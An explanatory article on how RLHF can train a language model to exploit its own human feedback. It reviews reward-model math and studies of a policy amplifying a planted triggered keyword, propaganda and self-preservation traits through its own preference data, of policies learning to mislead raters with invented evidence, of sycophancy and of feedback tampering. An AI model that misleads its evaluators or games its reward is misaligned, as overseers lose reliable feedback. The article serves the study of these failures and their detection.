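# Securing human feedback against the model being trained on it

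## From a model's answer to a training update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice suits the person who asked. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual procedure in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous. Raters, also called annotators, labellers or evaluators, supply the judgements, and many of them are contractors. Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs, which they adjust to increase its reward.

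Raters judge text that the policy wrote, and the reward depends on the ratings they record. The policy can therefore increase its reward by answering better, or by writing text that gets higher ratings without being better. Which of these is rewarded depends on the feedback pipeline, which covers every step from the policy's output, through the human judgement, to the resulting training update.

### What a rater sees and records

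*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes this work at OpenAI, based on leaked documents and on prompts seen by the news site 404 Media. Hundreds of contractors on the project read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. According to one instruction guide, replies should give accurate help in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, which can include where that person lives. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

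Suppose one such prompt comes from a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting. The policy samples two answers, which differ because it draws each word from a probability distribution. Answer A explains that the rules vary from place to place and asks where the tenant lives. Answer B simply says no and cites a statute that does not exist. A rater with enough time might look up the statute, but one in a hurry may well choose B. The database then contains a corrupted rating, which is a recorded rating that differs from the one a careful, informed and honest rater would have given.

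Companies publish little about what happens next, so the remaining steps here are the standard ones described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Raters often mark their choice on a scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training usually keeps only which answer the rater preferred, so a rater who was nearly indifferent produces the same data as one who was certain. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one.

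Outside vendors commonly deliver these pairs in weekly batches, and Lambert gives six weeks as a typical contract length. Buyers want the answers in each batch to come from a recent version of the model they are training, because models write differently and labels help most on text like that model's own. Buyers then pool the labels. They can take a vote when several people judged the same pair. If only one person judged each pair, they combine the labels later, when they train a single reward model on all of them.

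### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its last step with a small layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

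$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes nothing. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the rater actually recorded:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the half-trained reward model scores the tenant's two answers at 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The difference is 0.8, so the model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the rater was misled by the statute and chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$. The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference, whose magnitude is one minus the probability assigned to the recorded label. That is 0.31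 for the honest label and 0.69 for the corrupted one. The corrupted label therefore produces a correction more than twice as large, because the loss reacts most to labels the model did not expect and has no term that distinguishes mistaken labels from correct ones.

Over many labels, these pushes balance. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the score difference for that pair settles at $\log(70/30) = 0.85$. If the invented statute misleads ten of those 70, the difference settles at $\log(60/40) = 0.41$. If it misleads thirty, all of whom may have worked in good faith, the difference becomes −0.41, and the reward model ranks the answer with the invented statute above the honest one.

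### Updating the policy

The policy now answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the words of high-scoring answers more probable. No rater sees these answers. Left alone, the process drifts towards text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of the model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

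$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Trainers estimate it from the sampled answers, using the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If an answer has become 20 times as probable, the log ratio is 3.0, which reduces the reward by 0.3 when $\beta = 0.1$.

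This objective has an exact solution, which shows how errors in the reward carry through to behaviour:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Because the reward is in an exponent, a small overestimate can have a large effect. If the reward model overrates one answer by 0.2, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of that answer against any correctly scored alternative rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only about 1.5, but the stronger penalty holds back real improvements to the same degree. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the reward for moving was deserved.

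Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above expresses the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is identical for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when they go into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

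The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair, including any corrupted one, has the same weight of one half in the gradient. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, but it leaves developers without a separate reward model to test for learned mistakes before the policy learns from it. On the other hand, plain DPO uses a fixed set of answers, so the policy does not generate new text during training and discover what scores well.

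Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. Rejection sampling also selects answers this way, typically from 10 to 30 or more per prompt, but then fine-tunes the model on them. Both methods pick out the reward model's errors as efficiently as they pick out good answers. If one answer in a hundred contains something the reward model badly overrates, a batch of 16 includes such an answer about 15% of the time and a batch of 30 about 26%, and each time that answer is likely to be selected.

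### How much training still rests on human ratings

In published training recipes, much of the reinforcement learning now uses tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on one of Nvidia's open models, calls reinforcement learning on such tasks the primary training stage and places RLHF after it, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described running the two together, with each sample going to either an automatic checker or a reward model.

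Human judgement often reaches the model indirectly. For its RLHF stage, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used synthetic safety data and two collections of human preferences: Nvidia's HelpSteer3 and votes from a public site where visitors compare chatbots. A large language model trained with the HelpSteer3 method then compared every pair of answers the policy gave to each prompt. This model is an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person or alongside one. Its comparisons extend the raters' preferences to far more text than the raters read. They also save money, since Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more and that of an AI preference at under a cent. He adds that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the balance they strike between human and AI preferences is not public.

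Demand for human workers has partly moved from rating answers to writing tasks. In April 2026, Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported that 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers were working on OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, all writing realistic assignments from their own occupations. Rating continues alongside this work, as in Project Lily. Raters still judge tone, helpfulness, and how far a model should agree with the user, which no automatic check can settle.

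### Careless raters, attackers and the policy

Corrupted ratings have three sources. Careless raters guess, skim or run out of time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that quotes the Guardian's reporting on people who rate Google's AI, describes a worker whose time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, although she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Attackers give false ratings for money, out of a grudge or to plant a behaviour in the finished model. The third source is the policy, whose answers can lead diligent and honest raters to the wrong label.

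Random errors by a tired rater favour A as often as B, so they weaken the training signal without biasing it. Real carelessness can also bias the signal, since a skimming rater may favour whichever answer looks longer or more confident. An attacker biases the signal deliberately, but only through the ratings he or she controls, and rarely chooses which answers are rated.

The policy writes every item that raters judge, at least where developers collect ratings on its own answers, so a habit of phrasing can reach all the raters at once. It also makes many attempts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 16 attempts for each training sample, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 million for Nemotron 3 Super across 21 training environments. Much of that was checkable work such as mathematics and code, but it shows how large a run can be. A behaviour with a one in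 100,000 chance of appearing on any attempt would appear about twelve times in a run of that size. If the behaviour earns reward, training makes it more probable, so it appears more often in the next round and can earn reward again. The policy can therefore pick up a trick through training without having to find and remember it deliberately, as a human cheat would.

Two things slow the policy in learning to exploit human errors. Training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. Also, because human ratings arrive in batches, the reward model scores most of the policy's attempts without a person seeing them. During a run, the policy can therefore exploit only the human errors that the reward model has already learned, plus the reward model's own errors. Fresh ratings may correct these errors, or confirm them if the new text misleads raters in the same way.

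### What "targeting" the feedback can mean

Researchers sometimes write that a policy targets its raters, which can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. The most useful distinction, between an incentive to influence people and an intent to do so, comes from Carroll, Chan and colleagues' *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward in training. They draw the causal links as a graph and look for a path from the system's decision, through a change in a person, to the reward. RLHF contains such a path by design, because the answer changes what the rater believes, the belief determines the label, and the label sets the reward.

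The weakest sense of targeting is selection by training, without intent. If some answers happen to cite authorities confidently and raters like them, the update makes that confidence more common. Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce sycophancy when it overweights agreement and support. A GPT-4o update in April 2025 gave an extreme example of sycophancy. The path in the graph is not enough to prove selection because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a system may fail to act on an incentive if it lacks the data, training or capacity. An investigator doesn't need a view about what goes on inside the model, but must show that the feature spread during training and that it raises ratings when the rest of the answer stays the same. An audit, meaning a slower and better-informed second judgement of a sample, must also find no matching gain in quality. If retraining on corrected labels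 then makes the feature fade, the case for selection is nearly complete.

A stronger claim is that the policy has learned to discriminate between raters or users, giving each kind of person the answer that works on them. To do this, it needs a cue about who the person is. It has no such cue when a contractor only compares finished answers to a stranger's prompt, because the policy wrote the answers before anyone was assigned to judge them. When the rater also writes the prompt, as in Anthropic's early rating interface, the text reveals the rater's opinions and level of knowledge. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should do both jobs, given the worry about sycophancy. Stored memories about a user could also serve as cues. The test is to hold the request fixed, vary only the cue, and compare the answers. A difference alone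 proves little, because a good assistant should answer a novice and a chemist differently. The evidence has to show that the policy gives worse answers, by an audit's standard, to the people who are easier to please with them.

The strongest claim is that an agent understands its training and deliberately interferes with the feedback process to change the result. This is the plainest form of feedback tampering, in which the agent changes the feedback, or the people who give it, instead of improving its work. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The definitions they review also require that the system had other actions open to it and foresaw the result. Those conditions are hard to check in a language model because investigators can't simply read its picture of the world.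 They also cite a definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, which suggests a more practical test. Experimenters can cut the link between the interference and the reward, make sure the model knows, and see whether the interference stops. If the interference is only a habit that training selected, it should continue for a while. Written reasoning that mentions the training process would support the claim of deliberate interference, though a model can also repeat such reasoning from its training text.

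Some developers already penalise attempts at interference without requiring proof of intent. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes tool-use training in which the reward is normally the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus a deduction for prohibited content. If the model tries to reach the system behind the training environment, or to inject instructions, it receives a flat −0.25 however well it did on the rest of the task. The penalty is the same whether the model found that system by accident or went looking for it, and it applies only to attempts that the software detects.

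## How a model shapes the comparisons it is trained on

Suppose the policy's careful answers to the tenant, which ask where the tenant lives, also tend to recommend one particular law firm, while its careless answers recommend nobody. A diligent rater correctly picks the careful answer for its accuracy, despite the advertisement. The preference pair records only which answer the rater picked, so a reward model fitted to a few thousand such pairs will tend to give higher scores to answers that name the firm.

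An audit would confirm that every one of these labels is correct. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) uses its title as the name for this process, in which the model being trained influences the preference data so that RLHF strengthens an unwanted trait. The paper traces the process to two features of RLHF: the policy generates the answers being compared, and a label records which answer is better but not why. Selection during training is enough to produce it, so despite the name it requires neither intent nor anyone poisoning the data. It also differs from the case of a persuasive wrong answer, because here the winning answer is in fact better.

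### A keyword that travels with quality

To measure the effect, Hahm and colleagues built a policy that had the problem from the start. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two kinds of answer that they had GPT-4.1-mini write. One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning the keyword "AI", whatever the question. The other left the keyword out and told the user to do harmful things without any warning. The fine-tuning also tied the keyword to a trigger, a common two-word phrase in the prompt. The policy used the keyword in 42.4% of its answers when the prompt contained the phrase and in 11.8% when it did not. On an ordinary mix of prompts, about a fifth of which contain the phrase, the rate was 19.4%.

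The rest of the pipeline was standard. The policy gave four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair. Between two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.21% of the preference pairs only the best answer contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the worst did. The pattern was similar when twenty people picked the best and worst answers to 993 prompts, with figures of 36.05% and 1.31%.

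The researchers then trained the policy on the GPT-4.1 pairs. Both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the keyword rate from 0.194 to 1.00. Best-of-N sampling raised it from 0.20 for a single answer to 0.60 for the best of 16. The KL penalty did little to limit the rise under PPO because its coefficient was only 0.001. With that coefficient, the exact solution given earlier multiplies the odds of an answer by about 22,000 for every 0.01 of undeserved reward.

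The trigger phrase was unnecessary. A policy trained without it used the keyword in 45.4% of single answers. If the reward model always picked an answer with the keyword when there was one, the keyword would appear in 91% of best-of-4 answers and practically 100% of best-of-16 answers. The measured rates were 81.6% and 97.2%, not far below those maximums.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other traits. Three were kinds of propaganda (sexist, populist and militarist), three were promotion of a brand (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were behaviours that would help an AI system pursue almost any goal (self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning). All nine became more common as N grew. Sexist propaganda could be preferred even though answers were judged partly on harmlessness, which shows how bad the competing answers were.

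### What the pair counts teach a reward model

Imagine a reward model that can see only whether an answer contains the keyword. It gives such an answer the score $w$ and any other answer zero. Pairs in which both answers or neither contain the keyword have a score difference of zero whatever $w$ is, so they have no effect on the fit. For every 100 pairs, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

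$$41.21\,\log\sigma(w) + 0.12\,\log\sigma(-w)$$

It is highest where $\sigma(w) = 41.21/41.33$, which gives $w = \ln(41.21/0.12) \approx 5.8$. With that weight, an answer with the keyword would beat one without it 99.7% of the time. The exact value is uncertain because 0.12% of 5,120 is only about six pairs, but no plausible correction would make it small. The same calculation works for the other datasets in the paper, including two from policies with a smaller quality gap between the two kinds of answer.

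| Pairs | Only the winner has the keyword | Only the loser has it | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, GPT-4.1 labels | 41.21% | 0.12% | 5.8 |
| Main experiment, human labels | 36.05% | 1.31% | 3.3 |
| Keyword answers only slightly better | 22.56% | 0.66% | 3.5 |
| Keyword answers no better | 5.74% | 9.21% | −0.5 |

Best-of-16 tripled the keyword rate, from 11.0% to 33.2%, even when the keyword answers were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they had no advantage. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so answers with a small but consistent advantage win far more comparisons than they lose.

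The weight depends on the ratio of pairs for the keyword to pairs against it, not on their share of the dataset. This helps explain why a small amount of contamination can have a large effect. When the researchers mixed one-sided pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data, a 5% share was enough to amplify the keyword about as much as the original dataset had. In practice the share matters too, because real training runs are finite and one-sided pairs compete with the rest of the data.

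A real reward model shows a much weaker preference than 5.8. Hahm and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 pairs of new answers that were alike except for the keyword. It scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of them, by an average of only 0.61. The preference is weaker because a real model uses the whole text. In the training pairs, the losing answer also contained harmful instructions, which predict the result just as well as the missing keyword does. In pairs without the keyword, the model can learn only from quality. Once it has learned enough about quality to put the winner ahead by 4 points, it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.98, and the push from that pair falls from 0.5 to 0.02, which leaves little to raise the score for the keyword.

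The gap was far wider on the policy's own answers, where those with the keyword averaged 6.57 and those without it averaged −1.91. Most of that difference must come from quality, which was correlated with the keyword.

### Why better reward models did not fix it

If the keyword spreads mainly because it accompanies good answers, an unbiased reward model should spread it too. Hahm and colleagues tested four strong public reward models that had never seen the policy's data. These models favoured the keyword version in only 12.9% to 30.3% of matched pairs, but best-of-N sampling with them raised the keyword rate. One of them, Skywork-Reward, gave the policy's answers an average score of −6.3 when they contained the keyword and −37.4 when they didn't.

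The reverse test paired a contaminated reward model with policies in which keyword and quality were unrelated. PPO raised the keyword rate from 10.0% to 21.4% in one small model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. The reward model's preference for the keyword therefore does harm by itself, but much less than when the policy also puts the keyword in its best outputs.

Another remedy is to repeat RLHF with fresh labels. In each new round, the researchers took the best policy so far, collected pairs on 2,560 new prompts, added them to the old pairs, and trained a new reward model. They then restarted reinforcement learning from the initial policy. The keyword spread as before in rounds two and three, more slowly in round four, and much less in round five, when the policy's answers also improved more slowly. Over the five rounds, the share of pairs in which only the winner had the keyword fell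 from 41.21% to 16.88%, but the number of such pairs rose from about 2,110 to 2,590. The share fell because the fresh labels added some 9,700 pairs in which both answers contained the keyword. They added almost no counterexamples, as the number of pairs in which only the loser had the keyword stayed at about six.

Three methods for making reward models more robust did no better. InfoRM removes information from the model's internal representation that does not help predict the labels, but the keyword does help. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, which cannot remove an error that all of them learned from the same pairs. On matched pairs, InfoRM favoured the keyword 87.0% of the time and WARM 96.8%, both even more often than the ordinary reward model. The third method, from *RRM* (2024), adds pairs whose losing answer belongs to a different prompt, so that traits unrelated to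 the question also appear in losing answers. It cut the ratio of pairs for and against the keyword from about 340:1 to 2.5:1, and the preference for the keyword on matched pairs to 62.6%.

Under PPO, the keyword rate reached 1.00 with WARM, 0.67 with RRM and 0.59 with InfoRM. WARM's policy beat the initial policy more than 90% of the time, compared with 70% for RRM's and 64% for InfoRM's, where 50% would mean no improvement. This trade-off arises because the researchers built the policy so that its good answers come with the keyword, and training that steers away from the keyword therefore also steers away from good answers.

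Hahm and colleagues had more success in detecting the problem than in removing it. Their test identifies prompts to which the policy gives two distinct kinds of answer, one scoring higher than the other. For each prompt, they sampled 512 answers and converted each into a list of numbers from inside a language model. Using half the answers, they found the direction that best separates high scores from low ones. They then tested statistically whether the other half formed two clusters along that direction. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and two for an ordinary one. The trigger was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, which could help an investigator identify it.

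The test is weak at detecting individual prompts. Its AUROC was 0.74, meaning that a random prompt with the trigger ranks above a random prompt without it 74% of the time. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 56%, but the test's precision of 0.44 implies that 56% is the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms (28 of 50). The test wrongly flagged about 17% of the roughly 160 prompts without the trigger. Some of these false alarms probably arose because the reward model also separates good from bad among answers without the keyword. A trait that comes in degrees, such as warmth, might not form two clumps.

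### Matched pairs and answers from other models

The project page for *Alignment Tampering* concludes that developers probably need to separate quality from the unwanted trait when they generate answers, label them or optimise the policy. One way is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the trait.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, call such pairs ties and label either answer the winner at random. Collecting more of the original data would not have the same effect, because the link between trait and label is a property of the source and survives at any sample size. If the model's scores for the two answers in a tie differ by $m$, the average loss is

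$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Ties therefore teach indifference to the trait. In the keyword-only model above, adding ten ties for every 100 original pairs would change the weight to $\ln(46.21/5.12) \approx 2.2$. It could never reach zero there, because the keyword really does predict the winner. A model that also reads for quality can credit those wins to quality and drop the keyword. The push towards indifference is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest score gaps, and get similar reductions from fewer ties than random selection needs.

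One way to make a tied pair is to rewrite a winning answer to change a trait without changing the answer's quality, but someone must already suspect that the trait matters. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) partly avoids this by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. The reward model then learns to give no credit for whatever made one answer look better, such as bullet points, unless the content is relevant. This would not catch a trait that earns credit only in relevant answers.

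In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried a blunter method on five known traits. They added a trait such as jargon or vagueness to losing answers and trained reward models to rank the altered answers below the original winners. On matched test pairs, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It rose for list formatting (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%), because the models had not originally overvalued these traits and now undervalued them. Ties carry less of this risk because they do not penalise the trait.

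Sometimes the data already contains suitable pairs. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught a model facts by training it to prefer reference answers to its own. Many of its own answers were also correct and differed from the reference only in style. An AI judge picked out those pairs, and they reversed the labels. With two pairs that differ in both fact and style and three that differ only in style, a weight of 2/3 on the reversed pairs cancels the style signal, since $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. The cancellation is exact only on average, only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. The method would help less against a policy like Hahm and colleagues', which rarely writes equally good answers with and without the keyword.

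That scarcity also limits ties. In DPO, equal scores mean that training has changed the probability of both answers by the same factor. If the starting policy was 50 times as likely to write the good answer with the law firm's name as without it, a policy that gives both answers equal scores still is. Developers would also have to fine-tune the policy on good answers with the name edited out.

Good answers without the trait could come from other models, but the choice of models matters. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which a larger model always writes the winner and a smaller one the loser. If a trait appears in a share $p_c$ of the winners and $p_r$ of the losers, a classifier that sees nothing else picks the winner with accuracy

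$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

A habit found in 60% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's is thus enough to predict 75% of the labels. In Hahm and colleagues' main dataset, the keyword alone predicts 70.5% of the labels. In one of the two datasets that Curci and colleagues checked for formatting, markers such as bold type perfectly separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

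Drawing answers from nine models improved average benchmark scores for three of the four models trained, though the gains were much smaller than those from a dataset ranked by an AI judge. Variety helps because one model's habit appears sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the rejected one. It does not help with traits that better models share, such as longer answers. Using other models' answers also loses the advantage Lambert described, of having labels on text like the policy's own.

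### Asking raters for reasons

If a label's weakness is that it omits the reason, raters could supply one. The clearest test of this idea comes from robotics. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a person who always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The labels cannot show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" can. Their method turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and splits the representation $\phi$ of what the robot did into a part along that vector and a remainder:

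$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the first part account for the preference and prevents the rest from doing so. In tests with the colours swapped, reward models trained this way were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The tasks were simulated and had short, clear reasons, whereas "more helpful" would be a much vaguer direction for a language model to follow.

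For language models, *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added a term to DPO that trains the policy to explain each preference. The method matched ordinary DPO with as little as a third of the data and was less prone to long-winded answers. But a language model wrote the explanations after seeing which answer had won, so they were only guesses at the rater's reason and might well have praised the keyword.

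People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI answers and then justify their choices on a separate page. In 200 cases that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and people missed 91% of the swaps. Some defended the answer they had rejected. One person had picked an explanation involving the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. The experiment shows that a fluent reason is no evidence that the label is right. Because the justification page showed only one answer, it does not prove that people invent their reasons when they can see both. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, which would also make it harder to fit their reasons to the answer they chose.

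Even perfect reasons would fix only the reward model. The keyword can still spread if the policy's good answers contain it, as seen with the external reward models.

### Links that nobody built in

Hahm and colleagues created the link between keyword and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one. Real preference data contains weaker links. In 2,500 examples from a collection used to train several reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that an answer won 65.5% of the time when it alone used list formatting, and 54.4% of the time when it alone used jargon. These rates correspond to weights of 0.64 and 0.18 in the keyword-only model, compared with 5.8 for the keyword. Even so, reward models trained on the collection disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the matched pairs for jargon. The collection combines many datasets, so these figures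 are not evidence of a policy shaping its own comparisons.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a closer case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Investigators traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same task that did not. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word also spread to answers without the personality, and the investigators found it in model-written text that OpenAI had reused for fine-tuning.

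In this case, OpenAI's reward for one trait also reinforced another that nobody wanted, and the unwanted trait then re-entered training through the model's own text. OpenAI does not say whether human comparisons played any part, and a metaphor about goblins is arguably playful in itself, so the case is better evidence for the feedback loop than for the claim about raters. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause.

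## Answers that win approval without being right

The answers with the keyword deserved to win their comparisons, but the tenant's answer B, with its invented statute, wins only because the rater believes something false about it. As training rewards more answers of this kind, the ratings become a worse guide to whether the policy's answers are correct.

### Approval and correctness before and after RLHF

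*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares what raters approve with what is correct, using two tasks with known right answers. The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model being trained, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and argued for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

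The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering policy, one with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other with a reward model fitted to general preferences from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few ratings to fit a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how raters checked programs. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

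People judged 250 outputs from before RLHF and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
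|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column is the raters' false positive rate, which covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. After task-specific training, raters choosing between two options made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

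The raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before, but the wrong answers had changed. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. One program passed all four tests that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

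In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for being correct. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than before. Raters often marked "unsure" for the question-answering arguments, because this training had not rewarded convincing explanations. The control shows that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself, but it does not show which flaw in the reward was responsible.

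### What the reward model could not see

The most likely flaw is that the question-answering reward models never received the passage, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll discovered in the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models scored an argument from the question and the two options alone, so they could not tell a right answer from a well-argued wrong one. The code also cut the policy's passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original training, the policy learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

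They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1 and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and that limit may itself have encouraged dense code.

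Wen and colleagues answered that the limits were deliberate, since real raters cannot check long documents either, but their paper does not mention the limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the task-specific version. They accept that optimising for feedback from ordinary users has produced misleading behaviour in deployed products, and their doubt is about paid raters.

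The measurements on people are still valid, because the raters did accept more wrong answers from the trained policies. It is much less certain that a well-built pipeline would produce such policies. When the passage was available, a policy could get reward more easily by being right than by being persuasive. Persuasion increases reward most when the policy cannot find the right answer or the reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

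### A policy that has the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the policy has information that its judge lacks. A chatbot advises customers in a simulated shop. It sees a table of features for three products, while the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model plays the customer and supplies the preference pairs by comparing two conversations as soon as they end. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for a suitable purchase. As training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero.

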